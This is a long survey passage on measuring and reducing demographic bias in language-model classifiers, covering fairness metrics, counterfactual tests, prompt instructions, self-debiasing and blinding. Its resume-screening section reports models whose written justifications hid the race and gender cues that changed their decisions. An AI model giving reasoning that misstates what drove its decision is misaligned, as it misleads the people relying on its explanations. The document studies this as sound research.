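# Reducing demographic bias in language model classifiers through prompts and representations: methods, evidence and failure modes

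## How language models classify people and texts, and how group disparities are measured

A language model classifier uses a language model to assign a class to a text or a described person, such as toxic or acceptable, interview or reject, or likely or unlikely to repay a loan. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, that such a decision should not be based on. A classifier shows demographic bias when its decisions depend on a protected attribute, or when its decisions or mistakes are unequally distributed across the groups that the attribute defines, and either can occur without the other.

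Retraining a large model to correct a bias is expensive, and customers who only rent access to the model usually cannot do it. Much of the work on bias therefore uses cheaper methods: adding instructions to the prompt, hiding or adding demographic details, and correcting the numbers the model uses to represent a text. Whether these methods remove a bias or only shift it elsewhere depends on how the classifier reaches its decision and how researchers measure the disparity.

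### Two kinds of classifier

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A prompt-based classifier reads its decision from those probabilities. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) describes the procedure for spotting toxic comments with PaLM 2, a Google model. The designer wraps the comment in an instruction to output Yes if it is toxic and No otherwise. The model processes the whole prompt, and the program looks up the log probabilities of just two candidates for the next token, "Yes" and "No". A softmax function then rescales the pair so that they sum to one:

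score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" had a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.36, the score would be 0.60. The program makes the decision by comparing the score with a threshold. No training takes place. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used the same normalisation on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and found that the two probabilities summed to more than 0.99 on average. A low sum would have meant that most of the probability lay on other words, and the score would have carried little information.

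An embedding-based classifier starts from the same wrapped comment but ignores the answer. The program keeps the activations of the model's last layer, a long list of numbers called an embedding. It collects embeddings for many comments that people have already labelled, and fits a logistic regression to them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the embedding. Training fits the weights w and the constant b to the labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Because the score depends on a weighted sum, some methods aim only to stop linear predictors from recovering the protected attribute from the embedding, a property called linear guardedness.

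The second type needs labeled training examples. The Civil Comments dataset of online comments supplied about 405,000, and the trained classifier separated toxic from harmless comments better than the prompt did.

### Where one can intervene

Both designs offer several places to act on a bias, and the access required rises sharply from the text to the model's interior.

| Point of intervention | What changes | Access required |
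|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions, added facts, labelled examples | Sending text to the model |
| Input text | Names, pronouns and other cues removed or replaced; a sentence appended | Editing the text before the model receives it |
| Embedding | Demographic directions taken out of the list of numbers | The embedding, from an open model or an embedding service |
| Activations | Internal values altered while the model runs | The model's weights, and control of the machine running it |
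| Final score | Thresholds, or a small correcting model on top | Answer probabilities or an estimate of them, plus labelled examples with known group membership |

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, note that commercial models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude expose only their output tokens and, at best, log probabilities. People outside these companies therefore cannot edit the models' activations. When the paper was written, OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens. That is enough for a Yes/No question but not for a task with 28 possible occupations, so they filled each missing value with an arbitrary −50. Where an interface gives no probabilities, users can sample several answers and count them, or prompt the model to output its confidence in words.

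The oldest interventions act on the final score. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to correct any existing predictor using only its score and the person's group, by setting different and sometimes partly random thresholds for different groups. The system therefore needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision.

### Group gaps

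Write Ŷ for the decision, with 1 as the favourable one; Y for the truth, with 1 for a person who really is qualified; and A for the group. The simplest measure compares how often each group gets the favourable decision:

demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This ignores who deserved what. Two further measures take the truth into account, and both are rates within a group:

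true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues named the condition in which both gaps are zero *equalised odds*, and the weaker condition in which only the true positive rates match *equal opportunity*. *Bias in Bios* (2019) found gaps in true positive rates among classifiers that predicted occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. A classifier based on word counts correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would have found a smaller share of women than the data contained.

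Some studies divide instead of subtracting:

false positive rate ratio = false positive rate of the group / false positive rate of the reference group

A ratio of 1 means parity. The measure is common in content moderation, where the "positive" class is *toxic* and a false positive is a harmless comment that gets flagged. On PaLM 2, the ratio was close to 2 for comments mentioning Muslims, with Christians as the reference. In hiring or lending, a false positive is an undeserved benefit, so a ratio above 1 indicates an advantage for the group rather than a harm. Error rates of 2% and 1% give the same ratio as rates of 40% and 20%, so the ratio doesn't show how common the errors are.

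Definitions also vary between papers in smaller ways, so a gap of 0.10 in one study may not measure the same thing as a gap of 0.10 in another. Xian and colleagues report the largest gap between any two groups, while *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the true positive and false positive gaps into one figure.

### A worked example, and why the measures collide

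In a hypothetical example, two groups of 200 people each apply for loans. An applicant is qualified if they would repay the loan, and a group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants (base rate) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 points |
| Qualified and approved | 96 | 42 | |
| Unqualified and approved | 16 | 14 | |
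| Approval rate | 112/200 = 56% | 56/200 = 28% | 28 points |
| True positive rate | 96/120 = 0.80 | 42/60 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 16/80 = 0.20 | 14/140 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision (share of approvals that are correct) | 96/112 = 0.86 | 42/56 = 0.75 | 0.11 |

The classifier approves a smaller share of applicants from group B than from group A, and this holds among both qualified and unqualified applicants. It rejects qualified members of B more often, and it approves unqualified members of A for loans they cannot repay at twice the rate of unqualified members of B (a false positive rate ratio of 0.5 for B).

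Suppose an engineer now repairs this completely and gives B the error rates of A. The classifier approves 0.80 × 60 = 48 qualified and 0.20 × 140 = 28 unqualified members of B, which makes 76 people, or 38%. Equalised odds holds exactly, and approval still stands at 56% against 38%. The remainder comes from the base rates. With p for the base rate, any group's approval rate is

approval rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

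so if both groups share the same error rates, the gap between them is

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (p_A − p_B) = 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. A classifier that approved every qualified person and nobody else would have a demographic parity gap of 30 points here, wider than the original classifier's. Hardt and colleagues make this one of their main objections to demographic parity, since it rules out the perfect predictor. They add that it allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the approval rates match. In the example, raising B's approval rate to 56% means approving 112 people when only 60 are qualified, so at least 52 loans go to unqualified people and the false positive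 rate is at least 0.37.

The repair also lowered precision in group B from 0.75 to 48/76 = 0.63, against 0.86 in A, so an approval in B is now less likely to be a good one. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows more generally that when base rates differ, a classifier with equal precision across groups must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. If we hold B to A's true positive rate of 0.80 and precision of 0.86, B gets 48 good approvals and 8 bad ones, which is a false positive rate of 0.06, compared with 0.20 in A.

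Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for probability scores. It concerns three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group (about 70% of the people scored at 70% should turn out positive), the truly positive members of both groups must have the same average score, and so must the truly negative members. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions can hold together only if the data approximately fit one of those two cases. The work followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, while defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated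 for both groups, which is compatible with the critics' finding.

Neither prompting nor editing embeddings can change this arithmetic, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters for the task. The labels treated as ground truth may also be biased. If past lenders or managers discriminated when they recorded who "succeeded", a classifier with equal error rates against those records will carry the discrimination forward.

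The make-up of the test set can make a classifier look fairer for the same reason. If the original lender, with its unequal error rates, is tested on groups in which half of each is qualified, it approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 10, although the classifier is unchanged. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in published work on language models that classify people from tabular records such as income and credit data. Earlier studies had balanced their test sets by group and label, which improved the fairness measures by between 36% and 138% compared with realistic proportions.

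### The counterfactual test

Group gaps describe outcomes without saying what caused them. The counterfactual test asks about cause: it compares decisions on inputs that are identical except for the protected attribute. For a classifier f and an input x, following the notation of Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*,

counterfactual gap = f(x | do(A = a)) − f(x | do(A = b))

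where "do" signals that the experimenter sets the attribute instead of merely observing it. The test needs no record of who was truly qualified, which makes it cheap and explains its popularity.

Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no decision questions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan. They filled each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial categories, which produced 9,450 prompts. In a second set, race and gender had to be inferred from a name. They converted each normalised Yes probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and estimated how far each attribute shifted the log odds relative to a 60-year-old white man. A shift of +1.0 would raise a Yes probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and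 of non-binary gender were smaller when only a name conveyed them.

Some models change their output in response to almost any edit, so a changed decision is not necessarily evidence of prejudice. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested embedding models that rank resumes against a job posting. Besides swapping names across race and gender, they swapped names within the same group, introduced ten typing errors, and replaced line breaks with spaces. Rankings sometimes moved about as much under these non-demographic changes as under the demographic ones. Without such controls, researchers using a counterfactual test can mistake general fragility for bias.

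Counterfactual testing also covers only the cues that the experimenter swaps. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with an occupation classifier that uses logistic regression on word counts. They set its weights on gendered words to zero. Every counterfactual gap vanished, because biographies that differed only in those words were now identical to the classifier. Yet for most occupations, the true positive rates of men and women still differed. In larger models, the two measures occasionally disagreed about whether the bias was towards women or men, as they did for *dj* and *pastor*.

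### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Classifiers can still treat groups differently after explicit mentions of a protected attribute are deleted, because other words can reveal it. A proxy is a permitted piece of information, such as a college or a dialect, that reveals a protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues rejected "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring race or sex, because other features encode them redundantly. Text is full of such features. For *Bias in Bios*, researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles from biographies, then trained new classifiers to guess the subject's gender from the remaining text. With equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, these classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The deletions made the occupation classifiers somewhat fairer with little loss of accuracy, but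 the gap in true positive rates stayed very large for some occupations.

Modern language models can pick up much fainter hints. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, hobbies, volunteering and club activities typical of Singapore's ethnic groups and of each gender to otherwise identical anonymous resumes. The models they tested recovered ethnicity almost perfectly (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.925 to 0.997) and gender nearly as well. The researchers chose those markers because they were recognisable, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to what models would achieve on an average resume. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), which studied German resumes generated by language models, found that gender remained strongly recoverable after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewriting, partly through words like *ergebnisorientiert*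 ("goal-oriented"), but ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

A proxy may also carry information that an employer is entitled to use, so removing every proxy would also remove part of the application. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) signaled race without naming it by adding to anonymous resumes an alumni group at either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a predominantly white one, such as Georgetown. The paper concedes that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus.

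Deleting the attribute can fail in two ways. The classifier may still depend on the attribute through proxies, which makes the dependence harder to detect. Or it may respond only to real qualifications and still produce unequal outcomes because the groups' base rates differ, as with the repaired lender in the example. An intervention that removes the dependence on proxies does not remove the disparity caused by different base rates.

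### Four ways to move a bias

An intervention can make one number look better while the disparity turns up elsewhere, and there are four places to look for it.

The measured disparity can depend on which cue signals race. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models yes/no questions about short texts. When only the name in a biographical text changed, every model called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. When the same content appeared in African American Vernacular English instead of Standard American English, every model called the writer hireable less often, by 30.5 points on average. An audit that used names alone would have reported a slight preference for Black applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers trained the models against the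 form of discrimination that auditors can check most easily. This is plausible, but the study tested only finished models, so it cannot show how they behaved before any such training.

Bias can move to another group. The clearest case is over-compensation, where the correction disadvantages the group that the bias used to favour, as Törnberg's name results suggest for white-named applicants. Changing the classifier can also redistribute errors among groups that nobody was targeting. On PaLM 2, harmless comments about gay and lesbian people had a false positive rate ratio of 0.90 under the prompt-based classifier and 1.13 under the embedding-based one, so they went from slightly under-flagged to over-flagged. For comments about Asian people, the ratio dropped from 0.95 to 0.36.

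Reducing a disparity on one measure can increase it on another. The lender who equalised error rates widened the gap in precision from 0.11 to 0.23. Chen and colleagues observed something similar in trained models. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts reduced the counterfactual gap but did little to reduce the gap in true positive rates, and some methods aimed at one kind of measure made the other worse. Combining methods aimed at each kind gave the best overall results, which suggests that part of the conflict comes from training towards a single target and is not mathematically unavoidable.

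A disparity can also arise in another part of the system. Seshadri and colleagues examined a hiring pipeline in which an embedding model shortlists resumes and a language model then summarises them. The summaries hardly varied with gender and varied only moderately with race. In the shortlisting step, changing the name on a top-five resume pushed it out of the top five nearly half the time. Some of that effect reflects general fragility, which they also measured, but a fairness instruction in the summariser's prompt could not help a candidate whose resume was not shortlisted.

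## Instructing the model to disregard demographics

The easiest way to reduce bias is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. Such instructions seemed almost sufficient in early tests, but demographic gaps of several points returned when researchers later used them in longer, more realistic prompts.

### The instructions in use

Tamkin and colleagues tested ten instructions on Claude 2.0, covering most of what people use. The simplest is a statement that race, gender and age must not influence the decision, with "really" appearing once, twice or four times before "important". A legal version adds a warning that discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups would have legal consequences for the user. In another, the user gives a fictional explanation that a technical quirk forced the system to include the full profile, that the law forbids using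 protected characteristics, and that the model should decide as if it had received a redacted copy. Another is a one-line rejection of affirmative action.

Other instructions ask the model to reason in writing about how it will avoid bias and stereotyping before it answers yes or no. In one variant, the user also warns the model that its biases tend to favour groups that have faced discrimination in the United States.

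### Why an instruction might work, and what it cannot do

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a prompt-based classifier computes its Yes and No probabilities from the whole prompt, so a sentence about fairness can shift those probabilities, just as a sentence about income can. But the name or pronoun is still in the prompt and can shift them too, and the fairness sentence is not guaranteed to cancel that effect.

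One difficulty is that the prompt does not specify how large a correction the model should make. If a model favours one group by 0.4 in log odds, it has to shift its answer by exactly 0.4 in the other direction to neutralise the bias. Warning the model that it favours certain groups indicates the direction of the correction but not its size, so the model may correct too little or over-compensate. The redaction wording gives a clearer target, the blinded decision, which is the decision the same model makes when the protected attribute is absent from its input. The model still has to guess what that decision would have been, and an instruction can narrow the gap between groups while moving individual answers away from their blinded decisions.

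The other, more basic limit is that an instruction acts on one case at a time, while group fairness is a property of many cases. A model processing a single loan application has no record of its earlier approvals, no base rates, and no information about who repaid. It cannot detect whether it is approving 56% of one group and 28% of another, so it cannot act on an instruction to equalise approval rates or false positive rates. At most, an instruction can reduce the counterfactual gap to zero, which leaves any disparity caused by different base rates in place.

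### Early success on Claude 2.0

Tamkin and colleagues tested the instructions on the same decision scenarios in which Claude 2.0 had shown bias. They compared the instructions by averaging the shift in log odds, which they call the discrimination score, over seven attributes: age, four racial categories, female and non-binary. Two of the best instructions, the legal warning and the redaction story, reduced the average to about 0.15. A shift of that size raises a 0.50 probability of a Yes to 0.54. Several other instructions helped less.

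An instruction could also eliminate discrimination by making the model give everyone the same answer. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the researchers could not check accuracy and instead calculated the correlation between the decisions before and after adding the instruction. It was about 92% for both of these wordings, so the model was not giving everyone the same answer. The model could still have become more or less strict, because the correlation stays the same if every applicant's score rises or falls by the same amount.

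These results already gave some reason for caution, because rewriting the scenarios in other styles, with no mention of fairness, changed the discrimination score about as much as switching between instructions did. Emotional phrasing increased the score, and a formal bulleted list reduced it. The scenarios were also only a paragraph long, and the paper lists longer documents, such as resumes, as untested.

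### Realistic prompts bring the gaps back

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested resumes in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took just over a hundred real resumes from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and had models decide whether to interview each candidate, one resume per prompt. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

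- a one-line reminder that discrimination is illegal
- the legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements
- a three-paragraph statement on neutrality, which includes advice to audit outputs regularly for patterns of bias (a model that receives one resume at a time cannot do this)

With short prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was about two percentage points or less in every model, averaged over the four instructions. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details: the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o rose to between 6 and 9 points. Across all the settings they tried, including a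 rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps reached 12 points.

These gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller. To check whether the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted it, and the gaps remained at a similar size. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

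Results differ greatly between instructions, which the averages don't show. The table gives the gap in favour of Black candidates, in percentage points, when the prompt includes Meta's description.

| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line legal reminder | 14.4 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues | 4.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
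| Check for hidden assumptions | 14.9 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Long statement on neutrality | 13.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |

No single wording worked best for every model. The one-line reminder gave GPT-4o its smallest racial gap, 1.3 points, and Claude 4 Sonnet its largest. But with the same reminder, GPT-4o chose women for interview 7.9 points more often than men, which an audit of race alone would have missed.

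The wording of the instruction also changed selection rates for both groups. With the one-line reminder, Claude 4 Sonnet selected 53% of white candidates and 64% of Black candidates. With the request to check for hidden assumptions, it selected 78% and 86%. These increases of 25 and 22 percentage points were larger than the gap between the two groups under either instruction (11 and 8 points). A correlation with the original decisions can miss this kind of shift in strictness.

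The contrast between short and realistic prompts needs careful interpretation because acceptance rates also differed. With short prompts, Mistral accepted between 81% and 91% of candidates, which limits how large a gap between groups can be. (Tamkin and colleagues measured log odds instead of probabilities for this reason.) With Meta's description, it accepted between 30% and 53%. Some of the new bias may therefore have already existed with short prompts but been hidden by the high acceptance rate.

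That cannot be the whole explanation. With the one-line reminder and Meta's description, Mistral accepted 29.7% of white candidates and 44.1% of Black candidates, a difference of about 0.62 in log odds. At the short prompt's 90% acceptance rate, the same difference in log odds would be a gap of about four points, but the short prompt showed no gap.

### Reasoning before the answer

Karvonen and Marks also had models write one or two sentences of reasoning before deciding. With Meta's description still in the prompt, this reduced the average racial gap to between zero and four points, depending on the model. They then added the selectivity rule, which described a position with more than 200 applicants and told the model to accept only those in roughly the top 10%. The gap returned, at 5 to 8 points. (The Claude results here come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost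 everyone under the rule.)

For GPT-4o, the damage showed mainly in the gender gap. Its gap in favour of women doubled from 3.9 points to 7.8, while its racial gap rose only from 3.9 to 4.6. A gap of a few points can also be large in proportion when few candidates are accepted. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates, twice the 6.3% rate for white candidates.

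The selectivity rule requires comparing the applicant with 200 others, but the model receives only one resume. This might make irrelevant cues more likely to sway the decision, though Karvonen and Marks did not test that explanation.

The written justifications did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length before answering, and relaxed the rule to 20 interviews for 200 applicants so that it would accept more people. The model favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision flipped with the demographic signal on 63 resumes, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

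They published one of these pairs in full. The same resume, showing a long career in military IT, appeared once under the name Tamika Williams and once under the name Todd Baker. The model recommended interviewing Williams, describing the skills as transferable, but recommended rejecting Baker, counting the same government background against him. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

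Other evidence suggests that models do sometimes cite demographics in their reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. Using Karvonen and Marks's resumes, they found unmentioned effects of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black candidates, spread across seven models. For many combinations of model and attribute, however, the model cited the attribute too often for it to count as unmentioned.

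In a loan task, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A reviewer who reads the reasoning may catch some of these cases but would miss most. Instructions to think about bias before answering have the same problem, because careful reasoning about fairness is weak evidence that the decision was fair.

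### Asking the model to correct itself

Self-debiasing adds a second step, in which the model looks for bias in the answer options or in its own answer. Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, tested two versions on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the first, the user asks the model which answer options rely on invalid assumptions, then asks the question itself. In the second, the model answers the question, and the user then tells it to remove the bias and answer again.

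They used 15,556 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios built around stereotypes. A scenario might describe two students of different races, say that one wants an A and the other only wants to pass, and ask which of them is hoping for the A. The text never provides enough information, so the correct option is always some form of "can't be determined". The score combines how often the model errs with how lopsided its errors are:

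bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of errors that follow the stereotype − 1)

The bias score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 when the model explained first, and to 0.023 when it answered a second time. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.84 with the explanation and to 0.82 with the second answer.

A model can improve on this test by becoming more cautious, because declining to choose is always the correct answer. Its errors also appear to have become less stereotyped. The published figures imply that about 73% of the original errors followed the stereotype, compared with 64% after explanation and 56% after the second attempt. But a hiring classifier that must answer yes or no cannot decline to choose, so much of the gain would not carry over.

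Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, had less success with the same two methods. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to say which occupation the pronoun refers to. In half of the sentences the grammar does not settle the matter. For each of 40 occupations they computed

selection bias = share of sentences in which the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − the same share when it is female

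The overall bias is the average absolute value of these values. Sivakumar and colleagues measured them first from the model's next-token probabilities on the bare sentence, then again after prompting it with a multiple-choice question. They call the correlation between the two sets *bias transfer*. With ordinary prompts, this correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models they tested, so occupations that leaned male before prompting generally still leaned male afterwards.

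This correlation captures the pattern of the bias and ignores its size. If prompting halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Something close to this happened with Llama 3 70B, where prompting cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9% while the correlation stayed at 0.94. A high correlation therefore does not show that a prompt failed, and the two numbers have to be read together. These are the results for the smaller Llama 3 8B, with no worked examples in the prompt:

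| Prompt | Average selection bias (%) | Correlation with unprompted bias |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Explain invalid assumptions, then answer | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Answer, then remove bias and answer again | 29.6 | 0.97 |
| Reason with neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| State reversed stereotypes about "most" people | 9.3 | −0.47 |
| State reversed stereotypes about "all" people | 18.1 | −0.62 |

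The researchers wrote eleven fairness instructions, such as telling the model that it avoids gender stereotypes. The table shows results for the most effective one. It reduced bias slightly in those results but raised it by one to two points on Llama 3 70B and Falcon 40B. Both self-debiasing methods made Llama 3 8B slightly more biased, as did step-by-step reasoning, which raised its average bias to 34.4%.

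The placeholder method did much better. It replaces the original terms with neutral ones while the model reasons and then restores the originals, so it works partly by hiding information. But it lowered accuracy on the unambiguous sentences from 95% to 90%.

The last two rows involve statements chosen to contradict a stereotype, such as "most flutists are men". On Llama 3 70B, which had little bias to begin with, the "all" version tripled the average from 9.9% to 29.0%, and the correlation fell to −0.80. The statements over-compensated for the bias, so the model's answers now went against the stereotypes about as consistently as they had followed them before.

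Working out what a pronoun refers to is very different from judging a job applicant, so these results do not show that the same prompts would fail in hiring. Like the resume experiments, however, they show that a prompt that reduces bias in one model can increase it in another.

### Newer models

The direction of the bias has changed in newer models, which affects what an instruction needs to correct. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on pairs of job applications that differed only in the name, without any anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, recommended callbacks for white names 2.1 points more often than for Black names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.0 points. The results for gender followed the same pattern. An instruction that warned only about discrimination against minorities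 or women would widen the gap that many of these newer models already show.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant race or gender gap. This is encouraging, but the prompts were short, with no description of company culture and no selectivity rule. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with prompts like these.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota et al., 2026) retested an instruction to disregard gender on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models scored candidates from 1 to 10 based on 60 resumes in the standard Japanese format, each paired with twelve male and twelve female names. Without the instruction, resumes with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

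The estimated reduction in the gap was 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.07 to an increase of 0.02. Even a reduction of 0.07 would leave more than half of the gap. Relative to the spread of the scores, the gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and grew in Llama 3.3 70B. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording and acknowledge that another might do better. Because the effects of the four wordings in Karvonen and Marks's experiment varied so much between models, an employer would have to test any replacement on the model and prompt it intended to use.

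## Hiding demographic information from the model

Another approach is to remove race or gender from the model's input instead of telling the model to disregard them. The difference matters because people are poor at disregarding what they know. In studies of hindsight bias, people who have learned an outcome misjudge what they would have predicted without it, even when researchers tell or pay them to ignore it. A language model may have the same difficulty, but with a model anyone can check by running it on text that lacks the information and comparing the answer with the one it gives when told to disregard the information.

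### Pretending not to know

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared model decisions made with and without information about race and gender. They took the yes-or-no scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, dropped five, and rewrote the other 65 as templates with slots for race, gender and pronouns. Two genders and four racial categories gave eight versions of each scenario, or 520 prompts. For the blinded decisions, they used another 65 prompts that left out race and gender and used "they" as the pronoun.

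Christian and Mazor rebuilt Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios because versions of the same scenario often differed in more than demographics. They took sets of prompts that should have differed only in race and deleted the race word. In 91% of the sets, the remaining texts still differed. One scenario about military recruitment described 60-year-old applicants as anything from "young" to "elderly", depending on their race and gender. These accidental differences may therefore have caused some of the discrimination that Tamkin and colleagues measured.

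The models were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each prompt the researchers computed

distance from the blinded decision = |log odds of Yes with race and gender stated − log odds of Yes with both removed|

With no instruction about bias, Qwen's average distance was 1.34, enough to move a 50% chance of a Yes to 79% or 21%. Christian and Mazor then tried three instructions, and all three increased the distance.

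| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate by race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore all race and gender information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The request to imagine not knowing, which describes the blinded decision most directly, produced the answers furthest from it.

Christian and Mazor also used the more common measure, the average effect of each race and gender on the answers, and found that the same instructions reduced most of these effects. But both models' answers still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's bias towards women grew slightly under the last two.

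The average gap can close while the answers get worse. For example, suppose a model decides on a loan and a promotion, and its blinded decision in each case has log odds of 0, a 50% chance of a Yes.

| | Loan, woman | Loan, man | Promotion, woman | Promotion, man | Average gap (women − men) | Average distance from blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
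| With instruction | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The instruction has eliminated the average gap between women and men, but only because the two scenarios now have gaps of 2 in opposite directions, which cancel out. It has also made the model more lenient towards everyone. The woman seeking a loan has a 95% chance of approval and the man 73%, although the blinded model would have given each of them 50%. An audit that reported only the average gap would miss both problems and rate the instruction a complete success.

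Both effects occurred in the experiment. Qwen was more likely to answer Yes when race and gender were present than when they were absent, and each of the instructions made this tendency stronger. The reversals were clearest in a scenario about awarding a scholarship. GPT-4.1 originally favoured men in all four racial categories, by an average of 0.67 in log odds. When asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. After being instructed not to discriminate, Qwen went from slightly favouring women (0.22) to favouring men (1.19).

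A large average distance does not mean that a large share of decisions flipped, since a move from log odds of 5 to 9 counts as 4 but leaves the answer at a near-certain Yes. The instructions also changed the wording of the question, so some of the added distance may come from the new wording and have nothing to do with race or gender. The blinded prompts are not perfectly neutral, since a model may take "they" to indicate a non-binary person. But none of this would explain why the favoured sex reversed in the scholarship scenario.

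Newer models may be better at ignoring information they have been given. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model playing a character can avoid using information the character could not have perceived, such as a remark in a language the character does not speak. Eleven open-weight models used the forbidden information in most of their replies, although most of these models could correctly identify what the character had perceived. Most of the six proprietary models tested avoided using it. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because it is easier to verify that a reply leaves out a remark than that a small influence on a probability has been removed.

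### Redacting inside the conversation

Christian and Mazor showed each model the full scenario and asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender. They inserted a correct redaction as the model's reply to keep poor rewriting from affecting the results. The user then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to answer from the redacted scenario alone.

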